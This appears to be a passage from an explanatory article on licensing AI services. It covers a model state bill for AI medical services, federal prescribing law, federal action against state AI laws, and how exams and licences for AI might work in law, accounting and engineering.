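The model bill relies on the states' long-established power to regulate the practice of medicine. One class of licence covers services that have FDA clearance, and another covers services that don't rely on clearance. The bill compares the latter to laboratory-developed tests, which a laboratory designs and performs itself. In March 2025 a federal judge in Texas struck down an FDA rule that treated those tests as devices, ruling that they were professional services.

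That ruling is of limited help to AI companies, because laboratories already have to meet standards under a separate federal law and no equivalent law covers AI doctors. Like Utah's waiver, a state licence would not replace any FDA authorization the software needs. The bill partly reflects this, since it does not authorize anything that federal law expressly prohibits.

A single federal licence would spare companies up to 50 applications and keep them from applying first in the most lenient state. Under the model bill, a state would generally have to recognize another state's licence unless the other state's rules protected patients materially less. But creating a federal board would almost certainly require a new act of Congress.

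The model bill would also weaken existing boards. They could still discipline doctors for their own misconduct, but could not restrict doctors' lawful use of a licensed AI service. If a medical board tried to punish a doctor for approving 300 AI decisions a day, the AI company might argue that the board was indirectly restricting the service.

Federal law generally requires a prescription from a "practitioner licensed by law" before a pharmacy can dispense a prescription drug. In January 2025 Representative David Schweikert introduced the Healthy Technology Act, which would let AI qualify as such a practitioner if state law authorized it to prescribe the drug and the FDA had approved, cleared or authorized the software. To qualify, Doctronic would need the FDA's permission even if Utah's waiver law counted as state authorization.

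This is a sensible division of authority, because the FDA can test software and a state can decide whether software should do the work. But the bill would not create an exam, a supervised period or a disciplinary system, so a state would have to supply those. Congress has not passed the bill, which will lapse at the same time as the AI LEAD Act unless enacted first.

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose AI laws the administration considered too burdensome. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and Congress has not passed a general override.

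The administration has little reason to attack a state licence that opens the market to AI doctors. Illinois's ban on AI therapy is a more likely target. If Congress overrode only those state laws that specifically regulate AI, it could abolish a new AI licensing board but leave in place an old medical practice act that applies to everyone. States that want lasting authority over AI may therefore be safer amending their general licensing laws than creating a separate system.

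### Law, accounting and engineering

No legislature or regulator in law, accounting or engineering appears to have received a comparable plan to make AI pass an exam, work under supervision and hold a renewable licence. The legal scholars Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale have proposed licensing high-risk AI in general, which would require developers to justify a system before using it. Utah's supreme court comes closest to licensing AI in practice, because it can approve a named legal service and require data on the results. Britain's audit regulator suggests that firms certify their own AI tools, but does not certify them itself.

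Engineering may be the easiest of the three to test. A board could give structural design software hundreds of building problems with known answers, including some with unusual soil or hidden faults, and approve it only for the types of building it handled well. In accounting, a licence would make the most difference for software that helps with audits, since anyone may keep a company's books without one.

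Legal software would need different exams in different states, because rules such as the deadline for answering an eviction suit can vary. State supreme courts already examine lawyers on local law and could do the same for a chatbot that advises tenants. But a compulsory licence would have to be cheap enough for a legal aid group, or tenants who can't afford a lawyer could lose the chatbot too.
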